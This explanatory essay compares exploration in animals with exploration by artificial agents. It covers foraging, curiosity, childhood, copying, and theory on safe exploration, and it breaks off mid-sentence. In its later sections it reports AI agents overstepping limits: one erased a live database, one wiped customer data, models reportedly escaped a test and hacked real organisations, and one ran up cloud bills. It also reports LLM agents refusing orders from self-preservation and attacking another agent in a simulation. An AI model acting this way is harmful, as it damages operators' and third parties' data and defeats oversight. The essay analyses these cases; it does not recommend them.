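Researchers can often make behaviour look optimal by adding assumptions to the model. *Optimal prey selection in the great tit (Parus major)* (1977) tested five captive birds that picked pieces of mealworm from a moving belt. A model predicted that once the more profitable pieces became common enough, the birds would switch in a single step from eating everything to ignoring the less profitable pieces. The birds became selective gradually instead. The researchers suggested that they were still sampling the poorer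 prey to find out how common and how profitable it was.

The sampling explanation may well be right, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it. Almost any departure from an optimal diet could be explained as sampling if nobody predicts the amount of sampling beforehand. A bird might also misjudge the prey or change its habits slowly, as in Getty and Krebs's experiments.

Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, repeated the conveyor-belt test with prey in random order, so that the birds couldn't predict the next item. In 95% of cases the birds ate the more profitable prey when they met it, as the model predicts. But in 77% of cases their response to the less profitable prey did not differ significantly from always attacking it.

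The wider debate goes back at least to the late 1970s, when, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Optimal Foraging and Adaptational Hypotheses*, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the idea that natural selection must have produced every trait of an organism. Their criticism set off a burst of work on optimal foraging. Kacelnik avoided part of this criticism by calculating how much sampling to expect and then varying the conditions. Chen and colleagues partly avoided it by using settings from one species to predict the behaviour of others.

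Even when selection shapes a trait, it may stop short of the optimum. In the two-site example, a bird with 100 tries does best by sampling each site nine times, but a bird that samples each only five times gets just 2% less food. Selection is weak when the difference is so small, and chance may matter more. It is therefore more realistic to expect a bird to sample roughly the right amount than to find the exact optimum.

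Rivals can also leave an explorer worse off for finding something that would benefit the group as a whole. Suppose four birds live near an undiscovered patch of food that contains 12 units of energy. One bird can find it by using 4 units, but the others will follow and all four will eat equal shares. Together the birds would gain 8 units, but the explorer would lose 1 while the others gained 3 each. All four may therefore stay where they are, even if each knows exactly how much food the patch holds.

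## Why are animals curious if exploring is costly?

Unlike the four birds, which explore too little, many animals seem to explore too much. They work for food they could get without working, give up food or water for information they can't use, and play. This is odd if natural selection made them economise on exploring.

### Work, useless information and play

Biologists use the word contrafreeloading for working for food when identical food is free nearby. *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage* credits Jensen with first describing it, in rats in the 1960s, and lists about 20 other species that do it. In a zoo experiment described in *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo*, maned wolves could eat from a tray or search for food scattered among plants. They spent more time searching and got half their food that way.

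Not every animal prefers to work for food when free food is available. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*, found that pet cats would rather have the free food. Pet dogs will work for food but don't prefer to, according to *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference*.

Monkeys will also choose information that can't help them. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, let two macaques choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. One target produced a symbol that showed whether a large or a small drink of water was coming, and the other produced a meaningless symbol. The drink came a few seconds after the choice, and the two sizes were equally likely whichever target the monkey chose. One monkey chose the informative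 target about 80% of the time and the other nearly always.

The monkeys might have enjoyed the water more if they could prepare for it, for example by tensing their cheeks. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka therefore ran a second version in which an informative symbol always appeared well before the water. The monkeys chose only whether to learn the result immediately or slightly later, and they still preferred to know immediately. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices too.

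The animals in that experiment gave up no reward to get the information. In a later experiment, described by the University of Rochester, monkeys chose to learn the result of a gamble early even when this meant a prize up to 25% smaller.

Mice will also give up water for information. In *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking* (Bussell, Badman and colleagues, 2023), thirsty mice chose between two ports that were equally likely to provide water after a ten-second wait. Odours at one port revealed whether water was coming, and the mice chose that port 68% of the time. *Wouldn't you like to know?* (Thau, 2026) gives the figure from the version published in 2026 as 78%. By varying the number of drops at the informative port, Bussell and colleagues estimated that the information was worth 4 to 6 microlitres of water to a mouse, more than half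 of what it could expect to drink.

Birds can lose much more. *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* describes a common version of the test in which the informative option provides food on 20% of trials and the uninformative one on 50%. A bird that always chose the informative option would give up 30 meals per 100 trials in exchange for 0.72 bits of information per trial, ten seconds early. Decision theorists would define the value of that information as zero because the bird can do nothing with it. Yet in their review *To know or not to know?*, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) report that pigeons and starlings have chosen the informative option even when the other one provided five times as much food.

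Play is harder to test, because giving an animal a goal arguably stops it from playing. In the closest classic experiment, published by Harlow in 1950, rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without food or any other reward. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) mentions this work and other experiments in which rats accepted pain as well as effort, crossing electrified grids to explore somewhere new.

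### Curiosity as an inherited shortcut

The usual answer is that animals can't calculate how useful most information will be. Unlike the two-patch forager, a young rat in an unfamiliar tunnel doesn't know the possible yields, their probabilities or how many days it has left. But if rats that investigated tunnels usually left more offspring, selection could have given their descendants a liking for investigating tunnels, which guides them in place of the calculation.

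This fits Chollet's point that genes can carry only information that stays useful for a long time. A rat can inherit a tendency to explore the local tunnels, but not a map of them.

Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. An agent that fully understood the world would do best if it cared only about its number of descendants, but one without that understanding can do better if it also cares about intermediate things such as eating and sex. Curiosity would be another of these, though less directly connected to reproduction.

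Singh and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that animals like exploring only because they have learned that it leads to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn the connection. Also, a learned reward loses its appeal if it stops predicting food, but the chance to explore doesn't.

An inherited liking for information can make an animal choose badly when an experimenter removes the benefit that information usually brings. *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) argues that this happened to the starlings it studied. In the wild, an animal that learns early that it won't get its prey can abandon the chase and look for something else, but the starlings had to wait regardless of what they learned.

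A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a predator takes two seconds to find prey and ten seconds to chase it. It can hunt one kind of prey that it catches 20% of the time or another that it catches 50% of the time. With the first kind, it can tell immediately whether the chase will succeed.

| | Meals per minute from the 20% prey | Meals per minute from the 50% prey |
|---|---|---|
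| The predator has to finish every chase | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| The predator can abandon hopeless chases | 3.0 | 2.5 |

In the first row, as in the laboratory, preferring the informative option loses food. In the second row it gains food, but with these figures the gain disappears if finding new prey takes more than about 3.3 seconds.

The explanation also predicts that starlings should care when the information arrives, since a predator saves no time by learning at the end of a chase that it has failed. Vasconcelos and colleagues did find that the birds strongly preferred the less profitable option when the signal came right after their choice, but not when it came just before the outcome. Similarly, the mice became indifferent to information when the wait for water was only one to four seconds. They also left the informative port early on nearly every trial when the odour meant no water, so the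 information may have been slightly useful to them. But Bussell and colleagues found no strong link between how often mice left early and how much they preferred information.

Contrafreeloading may have a similar explanation, known as information primacy, in which an animal that works for food also learns where it could feed later. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* describes gerbils that preferred hard-to-reach food when it was hidden, but took the easy food when they could see both. The gerbils seem to have worked only when they could learn something. Animals also contrafreeload less when they have gone without food, according to *Food Grinding Behavior*, a review of why rodents crumble their food. The hungry sparrows in the aviary explored more, but they had no free food.

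A rival explanation is that animals want good news more than information. A light that always precedes food becomes attractive in itself, while a light that precedes no food has little effect, so the informative option seems better overall. Ajuwon and colleagues report that pigeons fit this account fairly well, because they don't seem to seek signals that predict only bad outcomes. Rats fit it less well, since they prefer the informative option even when no distinct signal predicts the food. Goldfish showed no preference for information. If the rival explanation is right for pigeons, their choices are weak evidence of curiosity, though those choices may still come from a learning mechanism that works well outside the laboratory.

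### Searching for the best reward

Singh and colleagues tested whether curiosity could be useful to a simulated animal that learns imperfectly. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that lead to more reward. Programmers usually reward the program for the result they want. Singh and colleagues separated the two. Fitness was the amount of food an agent ate in its life, and the reward was whatever signal the agent learned from. They then looked for the reward function r that led to the highest average fitness:

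r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)].

Here h is everything that happens to an agent that learns from r during one lifetime, F(h) is its fitness, and the average covers many environments. The procedure is:

1. Choose a reward function.
2. Place a new agent in a randomly chosen environment and let it learn from that reward for its whole life.
3. Count how much food it ate.
4. Repeat this in many environments and take the average.
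5. Try other reward functions and keep the one with the highest average.

In their first experiment, an agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid with boxes in two of the four corners. It could get food only by opening a closed box and eating the prey inside at the next step, before it escaped. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave the agent 0.3 or 0.7 points for having just eaten and 0.1 or 0.2 for having just opened a box. It subtracted a small fraction of a point at other times when the agent was hungry.

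In another version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. Agents with the best reward function spent that time running between the boxes and opening them, which looked like play. By the time food appeared, they had already learned how to reach the boxes. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but these agents ate less because they didn't stop for the food.

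The second experiment put the agent on a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent couldn't see a worm until it reached it. It also planned as though its current surroundings told it everything it needed to know, so it expected food where it had found food before. Its reward for each step was

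r = a × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The second term is a simple form of curiosity. It is 0 for repeating an action immediately, 0.9 after ten steps and 0.99 after a hundred.

| What the agent's reward depended on | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
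| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating (a = 0.147) and novelty (b = 0.989) | 408.7 |

Agents rewarded only for eating got stuck and did far worse than agents that wandered at random. With the best reward weights, trying an action the agent hadn't used for a hundred steps earned more than six times as much reward as eating a worm.

A short life limited the agent in the first experiment. Given more time, an agent rewarded only for eating would eventually have learned the best behaviour if the boxes and food stayed the same. The second agent had a mistaken picture of its world, which more time would not have fixed. Curiosity made up for the mistake by keeping the agent moving.

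The experiments show that selection for success alone can favour a reward for something other than success if the learner is limited. They don't show that animals became curious in this way. The researchers searched the possible rewards directly, without simulating inheritance or mutation. They also supplied the novelty term themselves, so the search could only adjust its weight. Since the options included rewarding food alone, the best reward function was bound to do at least as well as that, so the informative result is how much better it did.

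Exploring in these worlds also takes nothing but time. No agent could starve, get hurt or meet a predator, so the experiments can't show how curious an animal should be when exploring is dangerous. (Programmers now build curiosity rewards into many artificial agents, though *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that existing versions fail in characteristic ways.)

### Letting the young explore

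Exploring is less risky for an animal when others feed it and watch for danger. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, argues that a long childhood evolved partly for this reason. Children can explore widely while they are protected, then use what they learned once they are adults.

Human childhood takes a great deal of energy. A four-year-old's brain uses more than 60% of the calories the child burns at rest, about three times the adult share. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about age seven, but children in foraging societies can't support themselves until they are at least 15, so parents, grandmothers and others provide the rest of their food.

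The two-patch example helps show why protection matters. A young forager has more time to use what it learns, but also more to lose by dying, so it benefits most from exploring if an adult can reduce the danger.

Young rats seem to take protection into account. In an experiment that Gopnik describes, they preferred a cue that led to a shock over a cue that gave no information, whereas adult rats did the opposite. The young rats were especially likely to approach the shock cue when their mother was present. Researchers later found a similar effect of a parent's presence in preschool children.

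Children sometimes learn things that adults miss. In one experiment, people chose whether to put each block on a machine, knowing that some blocks would earn a reward and others would lose one. The rule depended on two features at once. For example, black striped blocks might lose a reward, while black spotted and white striped ones earned one. After one loss, adults tended to assume that a single feature had caused it and avoided every block with that feature, so they never saw the evidence that they were wrong. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule, though they also lost more rewards.

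The adults' mistake resembles that of an animal that overestimates danger and stays away. The children could keep trying blocks because a bad one did them little harm. If one block in ten had been poisonous, the adults' caution would have been better.

Gopnik's colleagues also tested children and adults on a machine that lit up when they put the right blocks on it. Both groups expected single blocks to work. They did equally well when the evidence supported this, but when it showed that only combinations worked, children were much better at applying that rule to new blocks.

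Other evidence is less clear. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* points to studies in which older children explored more broadly and younger ones repeated themselves. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* reports that children and adolescents tend to explore more than adults, but why this changes with age is unclear. Gopnik also acknowledges that childhood may be long simply because large brains take a long time to grow, in which case exploration would be a useful way to spend that time rather than the reason childhood is long.

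Children still use energy when they explore, and adults have to find the food that supplies it. But exploring is probably less dangerous during childhood. Exploring as a child also avoids the four birds' problem, because the same individual benefits later as an adult.

### Learning from another animal's risks

Animals can make exploration less dangerous for the group by copying each other. Suppose ten animals find an unfamiliar plant that has a 5% chance of being deadly. If they all taste it, the expected number of deaths is 0.5. If one tastes it while the others watch, the expected number falls to 0.05, and the group learns the same thing. The taster is no safer, though, so each animal would prefer another to go first.

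Rendell and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, organised a computer tournament to find out when copying is worthwhile. They offered €10,000 for the best strategy and received 104 entries. Each simulated animal could learn up to 100 behaviours, most with low payoffs and a few with high ones, and any payoff might change from one round to the next. In each round, an animal made one of three moves:

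- Innovate, which revealed the exact payoff of a new behaviour chosen at random.
- Observe, which revealed roughly what another animal was doing and how well it paid, sometimes with mistakes.
- Exploit, which meant performing a known behaviour and collecting its payoff.

Animals had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round. Those with higher average payoffs were more likely to have offspring, which usually inherited the parent's strategy. The strategies first competed in pairs, then the ten best competed together.

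The winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing. When the researchers allowed it to learn only by innovating, it came last among the finalists. This surprised them, because innovating took no longer than observing and was more accurate. In the first stage, 53% of observations taught the observer no new behaviour, mostly because it already knew the behaviour it saw.

Copying worked because the animals being watched were usually performing the best behaviour they knew. Under the tournament's payoff distribution, the best of two randomly chosen behaviours has an expected payoff 1.5 times the average, and the best of three 1.83 times, while an innovator can expect only the average.

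Discountmachine also gave less weight to old information. It estimated the current payoff of a behaviour as

w(1 − p)ⁱ + m[1 − (1 − p)ⁱ],

where w is the payoff it remembers, i is the number of rounds since it learned it, m is the average payoff of all behaviours, and p is the estimated chance of a change each round. If w is 20, m is 5 and p is 5%, the estimate is 19.3 after one round, 14 after ten and 6.2 after fifty. An animal using this rule knows when its knowledge has become too old to rely on.

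A population of only copiers does badly because nobody discovers anything new. As payoffs change, the animals keep copying behaviours whose payoffs have fallen. Such populations could maintain high payoffs only when copying mistakes introduced new behaviours. In mixed populations, the strategy discountmachine won even without such mistakes, because animals using other strategies discovered new behaviours.

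Strategies that did best in competition tended to produce lower average payoffs when everyone used them. Selection can therefore favour copiers until the whole population explores too little. People, however, may copy too little. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports findings from several research groups that people in experiments copy less than would maximise their payoffs.

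The tournament probably understates the benefit of copying in nature, because innovating was no more dangerous than anything else. An animal that watches another taste a plant avoids the poison as well as the work. (A language model trained on human writing similarly inherits what other people explored to learn.)

### Does curiosity refute the efficiency argument?

The starlings' behaviour shows that not every exploratory act brings a net benefit. Evolved learners may still explore in ways that tend to benefit them over a lifetime in the conditions their ancestors faced. A liking for information can be efficient in that sense even if it sometimes makes a bird lose food in a laboratory.

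This version is harder to test, because a biologist could claim that almost any wasted effort will be useful later. It is worth taking seriously only if it predicts when curiosity should fade. In line with such predictions, the gerbils' and starlings' preferences weakened when the information would normally have been less useful. But none of these experiments measured whether more curious animals leave more offspring, and the animals faced little danger.

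The argument is less secure when extended from a lifetime to a group. When animals copy each other, the group gains more information from each risk a member takes, but selection among individuals can leave too few members willing to take those risks. The case for sharing the burden of exploring is strongest between parents and offspring, because a parent's fitness depends partly on what its offspring learn.

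## Does the argument carry over to artificial agents?

Natural selection favoured animals that explored safely and without using much energy, because wasted energy and early death left them with fewer offspring. Parents can make exploring safer for their young but can't undo a fatal mistake, whereas a programmer often can, by saving a copy of an artificial agent before it tries something new. If nobody loses anything when an agent explores badly, nobody has a comparable reason to make it explore carefully.

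Whether machines should have a trait because evolution favoured it therefore depends on what a machine's mistakes do and who suffers from them. A game-playing program in a simulator and an agent with access to a company's records differ greatly in this respect, even if both run on the same AI model.

### Agents that can start again

The two-patch forager should never accept more than about a 23% chance of dying on its first visit to the unknown patch. Now suppose the forager is a program in a simulator, and its programmer restores it from a saved copy whenever it dies. Even if the first visit is fatal half the time, the program will need only two attempts on average to survive it, and each death uses only computing time.

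Copying also helps, because a programmer can send one copy of a program ahead and pass on what it learns to the rest. The copies have no offspring to lose, unlike animals, which would each rather let another taste an unfamiliar plant.

Simulated trials are often so cheap that wasting them makes sense. In Heesom-Green and colleagues' evolution experiments, the foragers practised for a total of 60 million episodes per run. A forager that learned from fewer episodes would save electricity, but the researchers' time spent designing it might be worth more than the electricity saved.

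A language model can also learn from human text which mushrooms are poisonous and which commands delete files, without trying any of them. But few texts describe how a particular company has set up its computers, so an agent that works there still has to explore them.

Evolution is also a doubtful model of careful exploration. Mutation keeps producing new variants, and many animals with harmful ones die young or leave no offspring. The lineage survives because it has other members. A developer imitating this process would run thousands of agents and discard the failures, much as Heesom-Green and colleagues did. One could therefore cite evolution in support of caution, by pointing to how individual animals explore, or in support of waste, by pointing to the process that produced them.

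### Hackett's objection to scoring efficiency

*The biggest mistake in AI research* (Callum Hackett, 2026) agrees that limited resources are one reason humans evolved general intelligence. But Hackett thinks that companies with enough computing power can do without intelligence by paying for inefficient solutions. Hackett objects to turning efficiency into a score.

It rests on Goodhart's law, which holds that a useful measure stops being useful once people make it their target. Hospitals rewarded for shorter stays, for example, may send patients home too early. Hackett considers two ways to score efficiency. A contest could set a level of skill and compare the resources entrants use to reach it, but developers would then build to that level by whatever means they could. It could instead fix the resources and compare skill, but nobody knows how to compare the resources that very different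 designs consume.

Much of Hackett's evidence comes from the ARC Prize contests of 2024 and 2025, which ranked entries by how many puzzles they solved. The 2025 winners modified the previous year's winning system and trained it on more and better artificial data. Their version solved 24% of the puzzles, compared with 16.5% for the older system. But it was probably less efficient, so by Chollet's definition it may have been less intelligent. This is good evidence against scoring skill alone, but it can't show what developers do when a contest scores efficiency, because these contests limited computing without scoring it.

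Hackett also argues that natural selection has no goal, and that animals use what they learn for their own goals. Training a machine with rewards is more like breeding, in which the breeder decides what counts as success. Hackett sees no more reason to call a reward-trained system intelligent than to call the fattest pig on a farm the cleverest. If that is right, adding energy and danger to the score would only mean that designers select machines by more criteria.

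This matters much more for finding out whether a machine is intelligent than for getting a robot to map a building without breaking anything. Goodhart's law concerns measures that stand in for something else, but an operator who wants a lower electricity bill can measure the bill itself. The criticism applies more strongly to counting an agent's moves as a substitute for measuring danger, because an agent can do a lot of damage in one move.

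### Agents that can't start again

Robots and automated laboratories can't restart after every mistake. A robot that falls down stairs may need repairs, and a laboratory that tests the wrong mixture uses up the chemicals.

*Artificial Agency Program* argues that capable agents need to learn in the physical world instead of a computer sandbox. Its proposed score rewards an agent for improving its predictions and subtracts the resources it used to observe, act, compute and keep memories, but it subtracts nothing for danger. The paper presents its proposal as engineering and compares it with building aircraft without copying the mechanics of birds.

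Exploring a computer network can also be expensive. InfoQ (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which an operator gave an agent full access to a cloud computing account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist network. Scanning means probing machines to find out which services they offer. It is one of several cases in which agents, or people with leaked credentials, spent thousands of dollars before anyone noticed. Cloud companies' billing alerts arrive about a day late, and an agent can spend a lot in that time.

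Software is easy to copy, but there may be no full copy of the data it works on. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"), recounts a case that a website developer described on Reddit. The developer connected Claude Opus 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, directly to the site's live database, with permission to study the code, run commands and fix problems.

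The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command works in a spare database, which it empties first, but the agent gave it the address of the live one. The command reset all 22 tables, erasing users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. It then started to rebuild the tables from outdated files. Two tables disappeared because they weren't in those files.

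Backups restored only part of the data. The developer recovered more from other sources, but still had to rebuild the site and fill it again. It was a personal project, so the harm was limited, but the case shows that the number of moves or the energy used may be a poor measure of danger. The agent was comparing two structures, which is a way of gathering information, and it did the damage with a single command that used very little energy. The same mistake would have been harmless on a test copy.

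The agent had treated a real system as disposable, a mistake that can also harm outsiders. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that models told that their environment was a simulation reached real organisations' systems and treated them as part of the exercise.

### Who bears the risk?

A sparrow that leaves cover to look for food risks its own life. If it is too bold, it may die, and its boldness becomes rarer in the next generation. The agent that erased the database lost nothing itself, but it caused losses for the developer and the people who had written the reviews.

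People may disagree about who was at fault. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported that an AI agent had wiped three months of customer data in nine seconds. According to Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), Crane blamed the AI tools and many people online blamed Crane, but neither side blamed the customers whose data it was.

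An animal exploring alone bears both the gains and the losses itself, but an artificial agent's exploration can impose losses on people other than its operator, which economists call externalities. Suppose an untested command would save the operator £50 worth of work, but has a 1% chance of destroying records worth £20,000 to the operator's customers. The expected loss is £200, so the command isn't worth running. An agent that counts only its operator's gains and losses will run it anyway, unless the operator would have to compensate the customers.

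Risk efficiency has to mean something different for a machine. For an animal, it mostly means avoiding harm to itself, but a bomb-disposal robot should readily risk itself if that protects people. If a designer copied an animal's caution exactly, the robot would put its own safety ahead of people's.

### Why an agent can't safely try everything

Even an agent that bore all its own risk would be in danger if it tried to learn everything. Much of the theory of learning agents avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can always get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) worked out what happens without that assumption.

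In their setting, an agent acts, makes an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1, over and over, with no restarts. Its value V is the average reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less. V* is the highest value that any agent could achieve from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

V* − V → 0

as time passes, with probability 1, in every environment that a computer program could simulate. The weak version requires only that the gap, averaged over all the steps so far, shrinks to zero. A weakly optimal agent can still perform badly from time to time, as long as it does so rarely enough.

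This demand may seem modest because it ignores past losses. An agent that has fallen into a pit meets it by doing as well as anything can in the pit. Theorists often also ask for low regret, where regret is the reward an agent has lost by not taking the best action from the start.

The difficulty arises because the agent has to succeed in every environment. Suppose an agent keeps passing a red button. Cohen and colleagues' proof that it must go on pressing the button is roughly as follows.

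1. Assume that the agent presses the button twice and then never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one, except that a third press brings the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this "heaven".
3. Since the agent never presses a third time, its experience is the same in both environments, and so is its behaviour.
4. In the second environment, the best possible value is 1 whenever the agent passes the button. The agent's own value stays below 1 by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero.
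5. The agent therefore fails in the second environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

The same argument works for any other number of presses, so the agent has to press the button infinitely many times. It also has to try every other course of action that a program could specify, however long, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

The fourth step assumes that no course of action in the real environment has a value approaching 1, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. Without this assumption, the agent might already be getting nearly the maximum reward and have no reason to try anything else.

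An agent can meet this demand and behave almost optimally if it explores less and less often. If it explored with probability 1/t at step t, it would explore about 14 times in the first million steps and 21 times in the first billion, and the number would keep growing without limit. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) had already introduced an agent called Inq that achieves the strong version. The more information Inq expects to gain, the more likely it is to explore.

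Now suppose that one of an agent's possible actions has at least a 1% chance of destroying it each time, and that the agent keeps getting the chance to take it. The agent's probability of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Since the agent never stops trying the action, it will be destroyed with probability 1.

A strongly optimal agent can escape destruction only if opportunities to destroy itself stop recurring. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because in the real world an agent with no way to destroy itself has usually lost the ability to do much else. They compare it with a patient in a mental hospital, where even a pen can be dangerous. A chess program can't destroy itself either, but it hasn't been incapacitated, because it never had those other abilities. For a weakly optimal agent that escapes destruction,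 the opportunities may continue, but they can't keep making up a steady share of its time.

The theorem sets no time limit on the agent's destruction, which might come long after people have stopped using it. It also doesn't apply to an agent that can rule out the imaginary heavens in advance, or to one that someone restores after each disaster. But the proof doesn't depend on evolution, so it gives designers a separate reason for caution.

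### Settling for less

One reply is to give up on asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out, whereas most people are content not to know.

An idealised agent called AIXI can do the same. It considers every environment that a program could simulate and takes the actions with the highest expected reward given its beliefs. Cohen and colleagues use a simplified version to show why it might stop exploring. One lever always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 every time after that, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will never give a reward. Each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before it.

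At the start, the second lever has a 25% chance of giving a reward immediately. Trying it once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries the lever at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries it again. If the lever starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent will not find out, and from then on it will earn half of what it could have earned.

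Another reply is to have a mentor explore on the agent's behalf. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that is more likely to hand control to a mentor when it expects to learn more by watching. The rest of the time, it does whatever seems best given its current beliefs. They proved that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero. The probability falls to zero because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. The proof assumes that Mentee initially considers both the true environment and the mentor's actual behavior possible.

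They also tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three agents that explored for themselves, including Inq. Those three kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

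Mentee's exploration is safe, but it can still walk into a trap if it wrongly believes that the way is clear. It also needs a mentor that won't lead it into one. In this experiment the researchers gave the mentor a map, but in most real environments someone would have to find the traps first.

Cohen and colleagues compare this kind of guidance to raising children. Parents let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck, and hope that by adulthood the child can judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

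### Caution learned from text

Nobody brings up a language model this way, but it learns from a great deal of writing by people who wanted to stay alive. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested whether such models act as though they want to survive. They adapted Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents gather resources on a grid. Moving used two units of energy, staying still used one, and finding a food source provided 50. They told each agent that it would die if it ran out of energy, but didn't ask it to survive.

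In one experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told each agent to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. The way was safe in half the conditions, but in the rest they warned the agent that it would have to cross a poison zone and would "die soon" if it stepped on it.

| Model | Followed the instruction when the path was safe | Followed the instruction when the path was poisonous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% |
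| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that larger models pursue their assigned goals strongly enough to override self-preservation, although GPT-4o doesn't fit that pattern well. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so each model probably had only about six runs in each condition. With so few runs, a fall from six out of six to two out of six could be chance in any one model, though it is less likely to be chance in three.

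Refusing may also have been sensible, since an agent that obeys but dies on the way brings its operator no treasure. The three models that always went ahead advanced only 6.7 steps on average, compared with 13 or 14 when the path was safe, presumably because the poison killed them.

The agents didn't always save energy when they had plenty. In a version with two rich food areas, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had enough, but GPT-4o agents kept exploring, even though moving used twice as much energy as staying still.

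Masumori and Ikegami think the models picked up habits of survival from human writing. That is plausible, and it would mean that evolution can influence a machine indirectly, through what people wrote. But these habits depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, whereas an animal's hunger does not depend on how its situation is described. When two agents were running out of energy with no food nearby, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of runs. After the researchers added one sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game, the rate fell to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether the models have formed real goals or are reproducing patterns in text.

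The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The poison experiment also didn't involve exploration, because the instructions stated the danger. It shows that a model without an evolved body may avoid a danger that someone has described to it. The agent that erased the database had a harder problem, because it had to recognise for itself that a command for comparing two structures could destroy one of them.

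## Which decision rules make an artificial agent weigh information against cost and danger?

An agent that recognises a danger still has to decide how much risk to accept for the information it might gain. Comparing every possible sequence of actions usually takes too much computation, so programmers give agents simpler rules. Most of these rules put a value on information, but few put one on danger.

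### Comparing regret with information

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed a rule that compares what an agent gives up now with what it learns. For each action, the agent estimates two quantities:

- the expected regret Δ, which is how much less reward the action should bring at this step than the best action would
- the information gain g, which is how much the result should reduce the agent's uncertainty about which action is best.

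It then chooses the mixture of actions π with the lowest value of

Δ(π)² / g(π),

where Δ(π) and g(π) are averages over the mixture.

In one of their examples, there are nine levers. One of the first eight pays 1 unit every time, and the other seven pay nothing. The ninth pays ½ if the best lever is number 1, ¼ if it is number 2, ⅙ if it is number 3, and so on. The ninth lever always pays less than the best one, but pulling it once shows which lever is best.

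Agents that follow either of two popular rules never pull the ninth lever. Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, and upper-confidence-bound rules choose the action with the highest plausible reward. Under both rules, the agent tries the other eight levers one at a time and misses 3.5 times on average. An agent that uses information-directed sampling pulls the ninth lever once, learns which lever is best, and pulls that one from then on.

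With eight levers, the ninth also pays more on average than a guess (0.17 units against 0.125), so a greedy agent would pull it too. But information-directed sampling would choose it even if it paid nothing, because it would still have the lower ratio of squared regret to information gained. Pulling it would then have a regret of 1 and gain 3 bits, for a ratio of 0.33, while a guess has a regret of 0.875 and gains 0.54 bits, for a ratio of 1.41.

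Information-directed sampling also gives credit for evidence that becomes useful only once the agent has more of it. Suppose one slot machine pays out half the time. A second machine has a 20% chance of being good, in which case it pays out three times in four. Otherwise it pays out one time in four. One win on the second machine raises the chance that it is good to 43%, which is too low to make the agent switch, but two wins raise it to 69%, which is high enough. An agent that values an observation only for its effect on the next choice will therefore never try the second machine, while an agent using information-directed sampling always has some chance of trying it.

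Russo and Van Roy proved that the agent's expected total regret over T steps is at most

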